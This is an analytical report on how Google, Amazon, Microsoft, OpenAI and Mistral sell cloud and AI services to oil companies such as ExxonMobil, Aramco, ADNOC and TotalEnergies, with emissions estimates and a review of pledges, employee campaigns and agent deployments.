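Greenpeace estimated the emissions from only one deal, Microsoft's with ExxonMobil. It started from the deal's press release figure of up to 50,000 extra barrels a day and assumed that 14% of this would be gas. Burning it all would release 7.6 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Greenpeace then allowed for the oil from other producers that these barrels would displace. A review of the research estimated the net increase in world consumption at about half a barrel for each new barrel. That left 3.4 million tonnes from the oil, or 21% of Microsoft's annual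 footprint at the time.

The half-barrel figure is very uncertain. Greenpeace gives a reasonable range of 0.2 to 0.8 barrels, which would put the result between about 1.4 and 5.4 million tonnes, or 8% to 34% of Microsoft's footprint. Its finding that AI could raise output by as much as 5% comes from dividing the same 50,000 barrels by ExxonMobil's planned Permian output, so it is not separate evidence.

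Greenpeace asked the companies to sign no new machine-learning or high-performance computing contracts with oil and gas firms, to wind down existing ones, and to leave the Open Subsurface Data Universe, a forum in which oil and technology companies build a shared platform for underground data. In the report's summary, Greenpeace objects only to contracts that help find or produce more fuel, but in the conclusion it calls for an end to all AI and cloud services for the industry, including pipelines and refineries.

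### What Google promised

In 2018 Google hired Darryl Willis, a geologist and former BP executive, as its first vice president for oil and gas, and it won contracts with Total, Repsol, Schlumberger and Baker Hughes. Willis left in 2019 to run Microsoft's energy business. Google then closed its separate oil and gas unit and took oil case studies off its website. In an interview with theCUBE, a technology video channel, Google Cloud managing director Will Grannis said the company would not build custom AI for upstream extraction.

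Google must have made the promise before the Greenpeace report came out, because the report quotes Grannis, as Oil IT Journal pointed out. Google repeated the promise to reporters when the report appeared. News coverage such as The Next Web's *Google pledges not to build more custom AI for fossil fuel extraction* (2020) presented it as a response to Greenpeace, and Greenpeace (2020) did the same in a press release a week later. Earlier criticism from employees and journalists may have influenced the decision, but Google had already been pulling back from the business for months.

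*Google Says No More AI or Machine Learning for Upstream Industry*, in the petroleum engineering trade magazine JPT, gives the fullest account of Google's terms. Google said it would stop building "custom AI/ML algorithms to facilitate upstream extraction" of oil and gas. Existing projects would continue, and oil companies could still use Google's cloud to store data and run their IT.

The wording leaves out much more. Google promised only not to build custom algorithms, so an oil company can still write its own on Google's computers or buy them from a software firm that uses Google's cloud. The promise covers AI but not conventional computing, such as the physics calculations that turn seismic recordings into pictures. JPT describes Google's best-known oil project as using Google's computing power to process large seismic datasets, and much of that work could count as ordinary cloud service.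 Google would not confirm whether the promise applied to midstream and downstream work. Read literally, "extraction" does not include exploration, although Google probably meant it to.

Google gave up little existing revenue. It had taken in about $65 million from oil and gas companies in 2019, less than 1% of its cloud revenue, according to JPT, which cites financial filings, and Oil IT Journal, which credits CNBC. If that sum includes the storage and IT services that Google kept selling, it gave up even less. Oil prices had also just collapsed. Google gave up more in future business, since the research firm BloombergNEF expected oil companies' yearly spending on cloud computing and advanced analytics to grow from $2.5 billion in 2020 to $15.7 billion by 2030, mostly for exploration and production.

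### Google's deal with Aramco

In late 2020 Google announced a partnership with Saudi Aramco, one of the world's largest oil producers, to bring Google's cloud services to Saudi businesses. Aramco might also become a customer itself. In Cyprus Shipping News' *Aramco to bring Google Cloud Services to Saudi Arabia* (2020), Google Cloud chief executive Thomas Kurian described the deal as a way for companies there to serve consumers better. CNTXT, a company Aramco founded with the Norwegian software firm Cognite, sells the service and advertises it to the oil and gas industry, among others.

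The Intercept (2023) investigated how this fitted with Google's promise. Kurian had told Bloomberg that Google worked with "the environmentally clean or green parts" of oil companies and not with Aramco's oil and gas division. He said Google's partner at Aramco was the "system integration division". The Intercept found no evidence of a division with that name, and Google spokesperson Ted Ladd said only that Kurian had meant a division within Aramco. The European Commission described the Aramco subsidiary that signed the deal as "engaged in the exploration, production and marketing of crude oil".

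Within months of Kurian's denial, Aramco was using Google Cloud to move natural gas through pipelines more efficiently. Aramco staff also used Google's machine learning to look for methane leaks. Neither use breaks the 2020 promise, because transporting gas and finding leaks are not extraction. But efficient transport helps sell gas, and nearly all the gas that does not leak is burned. Josh Eisenfeld of the environmental group Earthworks compared Google's position to refusing to sell tobacco while helping to transport it.

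Ladd told The Intercept that Google was "not doing work in the exploration and production business" with energy companies. This statement is broader than the 2020 promise because it covers exploration and is not limited to custom AI. It is also weaker because it describes what Google was doing in February 2023 and promises nothing about the future. The statement is hard to reconcile with Google's listing as a member of the Open Subsurface Data Universe, whose members want better data to help them find and produce more oil. The Intercept's other evidence is slight. For example, an Aramco exploration specialist seems to have attended a CNTXT sales event, but this does not show that Google did any exploration work.

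Ladd's statement appears to be the latest detailed account of Google's position. The company does not seem to have formally renewed or withdrawn the 2020 promise since then, though it may have done so without attracting much attention. It still seeks customers in the industry. ASME's *Google Cloud* lists the company as a sponsor of an engineering conference on digital technology in oil and gas. The terms of the promise would allow Google to sell a good deal to attendees.

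### Amazon's oil business and its employees

Before 2020, Amazon was at least as keen on oil customers as Google was. Gizmodo reported in 2019 that Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had won deals or partnerships with companies such as BP, Shell and Halliburton in two years. AWS offered them machine learning for exploration, automated oilfield equipment, and ways to move data from remote sites. Until April 2020, AWS promised on its website to help oil companies "optimize production and profitability".

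Amazon published a policy that, as Greenpeace summarises it, commits the company to providing cloud services to the energy industry to help it develop renewable energy faster. The policy sets a goal but doesn't rule out any kind of work. Greenpeace found only one example of AWS technology advancing renewable energy among Amazon's case studies, most of which were still about oil and gas.

Amazon employees had already proposed a limit. In late 2018 a group that became Amazon Employees for Climate Justice filed a shareholder resolution asking the company for a climate plan. The following April its members sent an open letter to Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, and the board, asking Amazon to end "all custom solutions specifically designed for oil and gas extraction and exploration". The letter is reprinted in CleanTechnica's *6,034 Amazon Employees Demand Company Climate Change Plan* (2019).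 Their request came a year before Google's promise and was broader, since it included exploration and all custom work, not only AI. Rajit Iftikhar, a software engineer, thought Amazon should go further and drop its business with oil companies altogether, according to Associated Press' *Amazon's growing ties to oil industry irks some employees* (2019).

*Burns Trust*, a critical 2024 report on Amazon's environmental record by Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, covers the rest of the early story. More than 8,700 employees eventually signed the letter. Amazon responded with a goal to reduce delivery emissions and asked the group to withdraw its resolution. The group refused, the board opposed the resolution, and shareholders voted it down. More than 1,700 employees then pledged to walk out during a global climate strike in September 2019. The night before the strike, Bezos announced the Climate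 Pledge, a commitment to reach net zero emissions by 2040.

The employees consider the Climate Pledge their victory, and the timing supports that view. The pledge set a target for Amazon's own emissions but did not cover custom work for oil companies. Fortune (2020) reported that in January 2020, 357 employees publicly criticized Amazon's climate record under their own names, defying a company policy that required permission to speak. One of them, the business analyst Amelia Graham-McCann, called it "unconscionable" for Amazon to keep helping the industry extract fuel while trying to silence staff. When Google made its promise that May, Amazon gave no sign that it would do the same.

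*Burns Trust* reports that at an AWS energy event in 2022, BP's American subsidiary BPX described using AWS to process seismic data from new oil fields ten times faster. The report also projects that AWS could earn $9.6 billion from oil and gas in 2025, about 10% of its revenue.

That projection looks too high, though AWS's oil business could still be large. If oil companies' spending had grown steadily along BloombergNEF's 2020 forecast, they would have paid all their suppliers about $6 billion to $9 billion for cloud computing and analytics in 2025, depending on whether spending grew by a fixed percentage or a fixed amount each year. The $9.6 billion projected for AWS alone is more than that, although the forecast could have been too low and the two figures may not cover the same services. A 10% share would also be about five times the average that Roussilhe and colleagues found for the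 digital sector as a whole.

In late 2025 Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published another open letter, this time about AI in general. *Let’s Bring AI Hype Back Down To Earth* asks Amazon to run its data centers on new, local renewable energy around the clock, to publish a detailed path to its climate goals, and to end "custom AI solutions for oil & gas companies to drill more oil faster". The other demands concern jobs, surveillance and weapons. By November 2026 more than 1,000 Amazon employees and 4,000 outside supporters had signed, according to the group's *AI Open Letter*.

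The oil demand is still there, but in 2026 the public argument has mostly been about data centers. Three Amazon engineers spoke at Seattle city hearings in June. Moon (2026), in *Amazon is investigating three employees who spoke out*, reports that Amazon then opened an investigation into them and that they accused the company of threatening their jobs. By November the group was campaigning to slow the company's data center construction because of its effects on jobs, power, water and the climate, according to *More Than 1,000 Amazon Workers Are Campaigning* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation.

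Amazon's shareholders have also concentrated on the company's own energy use. In May 2026 they voted on a proposal for Amazon to explain how it would meet its climate commitments while its AI used much more electricity. The board opposed it, saying Amazon already published the relevant information. According to *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026), Amazon said the proposal won less support than a similar one in 2025. A broader proposal would have made Amazon report on whether its AI sales matched its policy on responsible AI, but PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence* lists it as omitted from the ballot. Amazon does not appear to have held any vote like the two at Microsoft on AI for oil and gas.

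Amazon's latest climate announcement also concerns its electricity and would not change what AWS sells to BPX. In November 2026 Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Hurst (2026), promised in *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030* that each unit of electricity the company used would cause 65% less carbon pollution in 2030 than in 2019. Because the target is per unit, Amazon could meet it and still emit more from electricity in total if its consumption grew to more than about 2.9 times the 2019 level. The company's overall emissions rose 16% in 2025, from 69.6 million to 80.9 million tons, according to Newsday's *Amazon's standard-bearer act on climate is wearing thin* (2026).

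### Custom work and general tools

If Amazon had made Google's promise in 2020, BPX could still have processed its seismic data on AWS, provided it rented the computers and ran its own software. Novi Labs could still have sold its well-planning software to Shell, because Novi Labs had built it. But Amazon would have had to turn down new requests for its own engineers to design, say, a model that picks drilling sites. The number of such requests is unknown, so the effect on Amazon's oil business could have been small or large.

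The distinction Google made in its 2020 promise was already blurred. The Intercept reports that before 2019, Google's website described how Chevron had used Google's AutoML Vision to re-examine underground deposits that it had passed over because the data were unclear. AutoML Vision was a standard product for any industry. A customer supplied labelled images, and the software trained a model to recognise similar ones. The finished model was specific to Chevron's data and objective, but Google did not have to design an algorithm for Chevron. On a narrow reading, the 2020 promise would have allowed the same project.

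Other firms can also do the custom work, which lets Google benefit from upstream projects without breaking its promise. The Norwegian oil company Aker BP used Cognite's data platform, which runs on Google Cloud, to reduce its drilling rigs' idle time. Cognite has since added generative AI that can simulate scenarios and optimise operations, and CNTXT sells the platform in Saudi Arabia, according to Business Wire. Google supplies the computing, Cognite adapts the software to industry, and the oil company sets the objective.

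General-purpose models reduce the need for suppliers to do custom work. Google's Gemini Enterprise connects a language model to the documents and databases a company already has. Kurian says in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Our Data Centers Are Crisis-Resilient, Not Bound by Borders* that Google has built more than 100 of these connectors and lets customers add their own systems. An engineer at an oil company could connect a store of old drilling reports and ask which abandoned wells deserve another look. Only the customer's data and question make this an oil tool, and Google sells the same product to hospitals and banks.

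Oil companies still need specialised software to analyse seismic data and simulate reservoirs, but a language model that writes code can help their own staff build it. A lack of staff with those skills is one reason to hire a supplier's engineers. There is little public evidence of how much oil companies use Gemini this way. Google Cloud (2025) announced that an AI hub with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund would make Gemini available to organisations across the region, but that does not show that Aramco or anyone else uses it to find oil.

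Google's promise still limits what its own engineers can work on, which matters most to oil companies that cannot do the work themselves. Employees can also check it more easily than they could check a rule about how customers use Google's tools. Google may never learn what an oil company asks Gemini, but an engineer assigned to build a drilling model for one would know that Google was breaking its promise. Amazon has no such rule for its engineers to cite. That may be why the staff group still asks for one, even though it would let oil companies keep renting Amazon's computers to look for oil.

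## ADNOC's AI agents from Microsoft and OpenAI

Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, began with custom AI tools that each did one job. In 2025 it ordered a set of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans the steps of a task and carries them out using other software. These agents use OpenAI's models, and in November 2026 ADNOC signed an agreement with OpenAI itself.

### ENERGYai

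RoboWell is an example of the older kind of tool. AIQ, an Abu Dhabi firm that makes AI for the energy industry, built the software. ADNOC announced in a press release on Zawya that it was using RoboWell to control wells autonomously at Nasr, an offshore field.

AIQ has close ties to ADNOC. ADNOC used to own 60% of it, and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 owned the rest. ADNOC then agreed to trade an 11% stake for some of G42's shares in the data company Presight, which became AIQ's main shareholder. JPT reported that under the same deal, ADNOC's chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, would become AIQ's chairman. These ties make AIQ unlikely to refuse to build a tool for ADNOC because it dislikes the objective, though an outside firm might.

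ENERGYai covers many more tasks than RoboWell. According to World Oil's *ADNOC and AIQ launch agentic AI solution for global energy transformation* (2024), it combines a large language model with agents trained for particular jobs, such as analysing seismic data, saving energy and monitoring equipment. In March 2025, after a trial, AIQ announced a three-year, $340 million contract to install ENERGYai and related tools across ADNOC's upstream business (Gulf Today, 2025).

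JPT's *AIQ Announces $340 Million Contract From ADNOC for Deployment of Agentic AI* describes the schedule for ENERGYai. AIQ expected to finish the first full version, with five agents for subsurface work, in mid-2025. It planned to test the agents at several sites, extend them to thousands more wells, and reach all of ADNOC's 28-plus producing fields before the contract ended. There is much less public information about how many fields use ENERGYai today.

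AIQ developed the system with ADNOC's experts, G42 and Microsoft. It runs on Microsoft's cloud and uses OpenAI's models. Its data is organised with the Open Subsurface Data Universe framework, which comes from the forum that Greenpeace had asked cloud companies to leave. EconoTimes' *ADNOC Planned Three Uses for OpenAI Models in ENERGYai Program* (2026) points out that the contract announcement did not identify the OpenAI models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the work is divided between a general-purpose model and AIQ's specialised software.

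Microsoft's 2022 rules let its engineers help with specialised subsurface services only if the customer has a public net zero target. The first five ENERGYai agents are subsurface tools, and ADNOC announced in 2023 that it aimed for net zero emissions from its own operations by 2045. Microsoft can therefore help build such agents under its rules, regardless of how much oil ADNOC finds with them.

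*ADNOC’s agentic AI moment*, an article on the website of ADIPEC, Abu Dhabi's annual oil and gas conference, has the most impressive test results. It reports that early tests made seismic interpretation ten times faster and raised its precision by 70%. These look like the companies' own figures, and the second is hard to interpret. If precision means the share of faults marked by the software that are real, a 70% gain could take it from 50% to 85%, but no system that already scored above 59% could improve that much. The figure also depends on whose interpretation the testers counted as correct, since geologists disagree.

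### Agents for ADNOC, energy for Microsoft

In November 2025 ADNOC and Microsoft agreed to develop more agents together and build them into ADNOC's operations, to make those operations more autonomous. Under the same agreement, ADNOC, the renewable energy company Masdar and the investment firm XRG would develop "sustainable energy projects" for Microsoft's AI and data centers, according to The National's *Adnoc signs Microsoft deal to co-develop AI agents across its operations*. Al Jaber, who presided over the 2023 UN climate summit, chairs both Masdar and XRG.

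New solar or wind farms could reduce the operational emissions of Microsoft's data centers, and Microsoft could report the improvement. As with ExxonMobil, it would not normally report the emissions from any extra oil. The National gives no size or date for the energy projects, so the two effects cannot be compared. The word "sustainable" is also vague, and ADNOC counts AI data centers among the customers for its growing gas business, according to *ADNOC Deploys OpenAI Frontier at ADIPEC* (2026), an article from The Culled Criterion, a news site that writes with AI assistance.

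Brad Smith, the Microsoft president to whom employees had presented their memo in 2021, said in a statement in The National that a faster energy transition needed governments, energy providers and technology companies to work together. In that statement, he did not say what the agents would do for oil production.

ADNOC had already given its staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2023. It reports that more than 40,000 employees have completed AI training and that the technology saves over 70,000 hours a month. That is less than two hours a month for each trained employee, which is a believable but modest gain. ADNOC does not explain how it measured the hours.

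The results for oil production may be more important. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi’s Adnoc Uses AI to Reduce Unplanned Shutdowns by Half* (2025) reports Al Jaber's statement at the 2025 ADIPEC conference that ADNOC had more than 200 uses of AI and that they were helping to halve unplanned shutdowns. This claim, too, comes only from the company. If a field loses 4% of its production to such shutdowns, halving them would raise its output by about 2%, although much of that oil would otherwise have been produced later.

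ADNOC also introduced AiPSO, which it built with SLB (formerly Schlumberger). The system combines SLB's data platform, software from Cognite and ADNOC's own machine learning to monitor thousands of wells and hundreds of processing facilities. Engineers can solve problems in minutes that used to take days, according to Gulf News' *ADNOC gets new AI platform, inks three robotics deals at ADIPEC 2025* (2025), which cites no independent test. ADNOC started with eight fields and plans to use AiPSO in all its fields by 2027. In ADNOC's announcement, SLB's chief executive said that combining AI with industry expertise should bring "improvements in production and recovery".

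### What OpenAI Frontier adds

On 2 November 2026, during a visit to Abu Dhabi by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ADNOC signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and G42. ADNOC will use OpenAI Frontier, a platform launched in February 2026 on which businesses build and manage AI agents. The companies did not disclose the price or a starting date, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*.

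Frontier's main purpose at ADNOC is to coordinate agents that work on different parts of the business. For example, if an agent studying a reservoir lowers its forecast of next year's output, agents that plan refining and sales could use the new figure immediately. Frontier will supplement ENERGYai, not replace it, according to B.T.'s *Arabisk olieselskab indgår aftale med OpenAI* (2026).

ADNOC calls itself the first energy company to deploy Frontier. OpenAI's models were already part of the plan for ENERGYai, and ADNOC had introduced ChatGPT Enterprise to more than 40,000 employees. The new agreement makes OpenAI a direct supplier of AI for decisions about oil fields, and OpenAI will also help with cybersecurity and staff training.

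EconoTimes' *ADNOC Signs OpenAI Frontier Deal With G42, Gulf News Reports* (2026) gives the fullest account of the two planned uses. The first is field master planning, which ADNOC expects to take hours instead of months. The second is estimating the value of crude oil while it is still underground. Agents will continuously forecast supply, demand, prices and profit margins. They will also work out how a decision at one stage would affect the others, from production through processing, refining and logistics to sales and trading.

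### How an agent could plan an oil field

A field master plan sets out which reservoirs to develop, where and when to drill, which plants and pipelines to build, and what it will all cost. ADNOC intends to give the agents decades of records on its reservoirs, thousands of wells and hundreds of surface facilities. Some of the reservoirs lie on top of one another and share equipment, so the best plan for one can conflict with the best plan for another.

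Suppose two such reservoirs could each produce 60,000 barrels a day but share a plant that can process only 100,000. Teams planning the reservoirs separately may drill more wells than the plant can serve. A joint plan could delay some wells in the second reservoir until output from the first begins to fall. ADNOC wants the agents to find such plans by considering geology, infrastructure and economics together.

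Oil companies already have simulators that calculate how oil flows through rock, so the language model probably won't do that calculation itself. An agent can search old reports for the simulator's inputs, run the simulator on many possible plans, reject those that the equipment can't handle, and write up the best ones for an engineer. ADNOC has not published a description this detailed, so its system may divide the work differently.

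Some score has to decide which plan is best. ADNOC has not disclosed its score, but the usual one for a long investment is net present value:

value of plan *x* = the sum over all years *t* of [(price − cost per barrel) × barrels − investment] ÷ (1 + *r*)*ᵗ*

The discount rate *r* makes money earned later count for less, which favours early production. The second use of Frontier would provide better price forecasts. If prices were forecast to rise quickly, the best plan might leave some oil in the ground for a few more years, and if demand were forecast to fall permanently, it might leave out the most expensive wells. But a system like this will recommend more drilling whenever that raises the score.

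The score can also include emissions, and the result depends heavily on which ones ADNOC counts. In the invented field from earlier, extracting a barrel releases 20 kg of CO2 and burning it releases 430 kg. At a carbon price of $50 a tonne, counting only extraction would add $1 to the cost of each barrel and change few decisions. Counting both would add $22.50, enough to make many expensive wells unprofitable. ADNOC would choose which emissions to count unless a government imposed a carbon price, and Abu Dhabi's government owns ADNOC.

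### What people will still decide

ADNOC says its experts will "retain oversight of consequential decisions", according to Webindia123's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42* (2026). Presumably, a person will approve a new development plan before ADNOC commits billions of dollars to it. But ADNOC has not said publicly which decisions count as consequential. It is also unclear whether experts will approve each one in advance or only be able to step in when they notice a problem.

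The promise is hard to reconcile with how the industry advertises agents. In its article on ENERGYai, ADIPEC defines agentic AI as systems that make decisions and carry out complex tasks "with minimal human oversight". Much of the time ADNOC hopes to save comes from people doing less of the analysis. An engineer who receives a finished plan after a few hours has to look for the weak assumptions they would have learned by working on it for months, and may have several other plans to check the same day.

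ADNOC could test the agents on a field it developed years ago. It would give them only the records available at the time and compare their plan with what the wells later produced. This would also help the engineers see which parts of a plan to check most carefully. None of the companies appears to have published such a test.

The promised oversight mainly protects ADNOC against costly or dangerous mistakes and does not commit the experts to considering the climate. An engineer can review a plan carefully, find no errors, and approve it because it produces more oil at a lower cost.

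### Carbon intensity and production targets

*ADNOC, AIQ sign $340M deal to deploy AI across upstream operations* includes a promise that ENERGYai will help ADNOC "reduce carbon intensity", but the announcement does not appear to give a figure. The claim is plausible, because better seismic interpretation could mean fewer failed wells and steadier operation usually wastes less energy. Energy efficiency was one of ENERGYai's main uses when ADNOC and AIQ announced it in 2024, but JPT's account of the 2025 contract lists seismic analysis, geological modelling and process monitoring instead. The first five agents all concern the subsurface. Saving energy may still be part of the project, but it doesn't seem to have come first.

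ADNOC has been much more specific about production. In 2022 it brought forward its target of five million barrels a day of oil production capacity from 2030 to 2027. It now wants AiPSO in every field by 2027 too. Capacity is the amount a company could pump, which can be well above what it sells, but ADNOC would have little reason to pay for capacity it never expected to use.

ADNOC also intends to use AI in individual expansion projects. According to Digital Refining, it announced a plan in May 2025 to raise capacity at Upper Zakum, an offshore oil field, in phases with the help of AI. On the day of the OpenAI signing, ADNOC gave final approval to Ruwais Diyab, its first large development of unconventional gas, which does not flow easily out of the rock that holds it. The Culled Criterion, citing the state news agency, reports that the project will produce 345 million cubic feet a day for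 25 years, starting in 2029, and that its drilling involved AI.

Burning that much gas would release nearly 7 million tonnes of CO2 a year, not far below the 7.8 million tonnes from the extra oil that ExxonMobil hoped to get in the Permian. This is an upper estimate, because raw gas contains other substances and some of the gas may replace coal. AI's share is unknown and could be small. Still, the estimate gives a rough sense of the size of the projects that ADNOC's agents will help to plan. With this much growth, ADNOC's total emissions could rise even if its carbon intensity fell.

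### OpenAI's position

OpenAI does not appear to have commented on the agreement's effect on emissions. In a statement quoted by Webindia123, Altman praised the UAE for bringing AI into the public and private sectors and referred to "a shared commitment to safety, accessibility and responsible innovation". He was speaking about all four agreements that OpenAI signed with Abu Dhabi organisations that day, which may partly explain why he mentioned neither oil nor the climate. The news reports of the signing quote no critics, so OpenAI had no objections to answer there.

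OpenAI does a lot of other business with Abu Dhabi. The state-backed investment fund MGX was one of the lead investors in a $122 billion funding round for OpenAI, The Culled Criterion reports, citing The National. G42 is a partner in a data center planned to use one gigawatt of power, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. These ties would make it harder for OpenAI to turn ADNOC down, though there is no evidence that they influenced this agreement. ADNOC could also easily have found another supplier. It already had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft, and MGX has also invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

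OpenAI can set usage rules for its models, but ADNOC's system will run on G42's computers in the UAE. The companies have not said whether OpenAI will be able to see what ADNOC asks its agents to do, or who will build the agents. If OpenAI's engineers help design the field planner, they will be doing the kind of work that Google promised in 2020 to stop doing. But ADNOC and G42 could build the same planner themselves on Frontier, and a rule like Google's would allow it.

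## TotalEnergies and Mistral's move from low-carbon projects to oil exploration

The French AI company Mistral has announced two agreements with the French oil and gas company TotalEnergies. In June 2025, they set up a joint laboratory with an emphasis on low-carbon energy. In September 2026, they started a three-year program, worth more than €100 million, to build AI models for finding and developing oil and gas reservoirs. Neither company has said that the new program replaces the earlier work. Mistral's role in the new program is clearer than OpenAI's at ADNOC because Mistral's staff will help build the models.

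### The 2025 laboratory

TotalEnergies announced three initial projects in June 2025. The first was an assistant to help its 1,000 researchers "develop new energies and reduce the Company's environmental footprint". The second was software to help industrial sites perform better and emit less CO2, and the third would help customers save energy. The laboratory would also test other uses of AI, especially in renewable energy production.

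The companies did not publish a budget. Lo Nostro and Hernandez (2025) wrote in the Reuters report *TotalEnergies forms AI partnership with French startup Mistral* that no physical laboratory was planned and that the teams had already started meeting at the companies' existing sites.

The stated aims of these projects leaned clearly towards low-carbon energy and lower emissions, but the projects did not rule out work on oil. TotalEnergies' industrial sites include refineries and oil platforms, and a platform that performs better may produce more. An assistant that summarises research on batteries can also summarise research on reservoir rock.

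TotalEnergies was already using AI to look for oil. In the 2025 announcement, it acknowledged that it had mainly used AI in earth science and equipment maintenance. A year earlier, TotalEnergies (2024) had agreed to develop underground modelling software with SLB to optimise production, lower the carbon intensity of existing fields and support carbon storage. The 2026 agreement was therefore a bigger change for Mistral's work with TotalEnergies than for TotalEnergies itself.

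### How the aims changed

| | June 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Field of work | AI for all of TotalEnergies' energy businesses, "especially in low-carbon energies" | "exploration, characterization and development of oil and gas reservoirs" |
| Aim for existing sites | "enhance the performance of its industrial assets and lower its CO₂ emissions" | "optimizing and extending the life of existing projects" |
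| From TotalEnergies | Expertise in energy production, particularly renewable and low-carbon | Underground data, geologists and reservoir engineers |
| From Mistral | AI technology and experts | AI models and scientific and technical staff |
| Published budget | None | More than €100 million over three years |

*TotalEnergies Announces A Partnership With Mistral To Develop Frontier AI Models*, the 2026 announcement that Oil & Gas Online reprinted, contains no emissions goal and doesn't mention carbon storage. TotalEnergies' chief executive, Patrick Pouyanné, said that exploration and reservoir engineering were among the areas where AI could "create the greatest value for our activities". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said he was delighted to take the collaboration "to the next level".

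The companies call the planned systems "frontier" models, a term that usually refers to the most capable general-purpose models. But *TotalEnergies fait appel à Mistral pour développer des outils d'IA* (2026), a report by the French financial newswire Agefi-Dow Jones on ABC Bourse, describes them as custom-made tools for oil and gas exploration. Google's 2020 promise would rule out building a model for developing reservoirs.

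TotalEnergies has many places to use such tools. According to headlines ABC Bourse lists for the two weeks before the agreement, the company announced a discovery off Angola, won new exploration permits and became operator of Mopane, a giant field in Namibia.

### What a reservoir model has to learn

The companies have not published a design for their models, but a useful model would have to combine the several kinds of data that oil companies hold about a reservoir.

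A seismic survey covers a whole field but often blurs layers thinner than about ten metres. Instruments lowered into a well can detect layers less than a metre thick, but only close to the hole. Companies also keep rock samples, production records and decades of written reports. The model has to learn that a bright line in a seismic picture and the words "tight sandstone" in an old report may represent the same layer. It then has to estimate what lies between the wells, where there are no rock samples.

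A language model can learn the vocabulary of the reports through further training. To use seismic data, it needs either an added component trained on that data or access to separate software that interprets the data. TotalEnergies and Mistral plan to use agentic AI, so their language model may run other programs, as ADNOC's agents probably will.

TotalEnergies says the program will draw on "next to 10 petaflops of data". A petaflop is a measure of computing speed, so the company probably meant petabytes. Ten petabytes is 10 million gigabytes, but a sample that large can still be biased. Oil companies drill where they expect to find oil, so they have much better records of promising rock than of other rock. A model trained on those records could do well near old fields and badly where the company has hardly drilled.

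The model also has to express how uncertain it is, and the companies say they want it to generate "multiple scenarios". A standard formula for the size of a reservoir shows why one estimate isn't enough:

recoverable oil = *A* × *h* × *φ* × (1 − *S*) × *R* ÷ *B*

Here *A* is the reservoir's area, *h* its thickness, *φ* the share of the rock that is empty space, and *S* the share of that space filled with water. *R* is the fraction of the oil that the wells can recover, and *B* corrects for how much the oil shrinks on its way to the surface.

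A hypothetical reservoir covers 10 square kilometres, with *S* at 30%, *R* at 35% and *B* at 1.3. If the layer is 20 metres thick and 20% of it is empty space, the wells can recover about 47 million barrels. With 15 metres and 15%, the total is 27 million, and with 25 metres and 25% it is 74 million. Fairly small errors in estimating thickness and empty space can therefore change whether a field appears worth developing. Engineers also need to know how likely each scenario is, and even a long list can leave out the true one.

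### Which decisions the models could change

In exploration, the main decision is whether to drill. A simple version of the calculation is

expected profit = *p* × *V* − *C*

where *p* is the chance of finding a usable reservoir, *V* is what the discovery would be worth, and *C* is the cost of the well. Suppose a well costs $100 million and a discovery would be worth $600 million. At a 15% chance of success, the company expects to lose $10 million. If a new interpretation of the data raises the chance to 25%, it expects to gain $50 million and has a reason to drill.

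A new interpretation can also lower the estimated chance of finding oil at a site and save the company from drilling a dry well. That avoids some drilling emissions, but the company may spend the savings on a better site. A more accurate model would therefore probably help the company find more oil for the same exploration budget, even if the company rejected many sites because of it.

After a discovery, engineers characterise the reservoir by working out how much oil it holds and how easily the oil flows. They use the results to decide whether to develop the field and, if so, to draw up a plan like those ADNOC wants its agents to produce.

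Extending the life of existing projects is the aim that could affect emissions most directly. An oil field usually closes when its oil sales no longer cover its running costs. Suppose a field's output falls by 8% a year and it has to close at 3,000 barrels a day. If AI cut the running costs by a fifth, the field could stay open until output fell to 2,400 barrels a day, about 2.7 years later. It would produce another 2.6 million barrels, and burning them would release about 1.1 million tonnes of CO2. The net increase in emissions would be smaller, because some of this oil would displace other producers' oil. But the extra oil would probably stay in the ground without AI, whereas the faster repairs at ExxonMobil's Permian wells mostly brought production forward.

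### What happened to the low-carbon projects

Neither company appears to have published results from the 2025 projects. In April 2026, ten months after the agreement, Mistral (2026) still described the partnership on a customer page in terms of low-carbon energy and lower emissions, but gave no example of a finished tool and no figure for CO2 saved. The September announcement does not mention the researchers' assistant or the other 2025 projects, which could be in use, still in development or abandoned. The companies have not explained whether the "joint scientific laboratory" they announced in 2026 is separate from the "joint innovation lab" of 2025.

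Mistral's advertising had changed by November 2026. Its page for energy companies, *Sovereign AI for energy, utilities and natural resources*, stated that TotalEnergies "is accelerating reservoir exploration". The only support given is Pouyanné's September remark that the companies "aim to develop" new tools. The page is evidence of what Mistral now wants to sell, but it does not show that the models work.

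The reservoir models also seem to have no public test results, which is unsurprising so soon after the start. According to the 2026 review by Dou and colleagues, fault detection is the only main seismic task close to stable large-scale use. TotalEnergies and Mistral want to do much more than detect faults, which gives some reason for caution.

They could test a model by hiding the results of some existing wells and asking it to predict the rock there. For comparison, geologists and TotalEnergies' current software would predict the rock at the same wells from the same data. The test would be most informative in a region that the developers had left out of the training data, since finding new fields depends on working in unfamiliar places.

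### Who pays and who owns the models

The companies describe the program as "representing an investment of more than €100 million" without saying who is investing, and press reports differ. Journal du Net's *TotalEnergies s'allie à Mistral pour développer l'intelligence artificielle dans l'exploration pétrolière* (2026) reports that TotalEnergies is making the investment. Sloat (2026), in *Totalenergies will mit Mistral KI für Lagerstättenerkundung entwickeln*, a Dow Jones report, writes that both companies will invest. The total could include TotalEnergies geologists' salaries or computer costs, so it is not necessarily what Mistral will earn.

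It is also only partly clear who will own the models, because the companies have not published the contract. TotalEnergies says the partnership will "create proprietary models", which suggests the company will own them or at least control who uses them. Mensch spoke of AI that protects customers' intellectual property, and Mistral tells energy companies on its sales page that they can keep "the intelligence you create".

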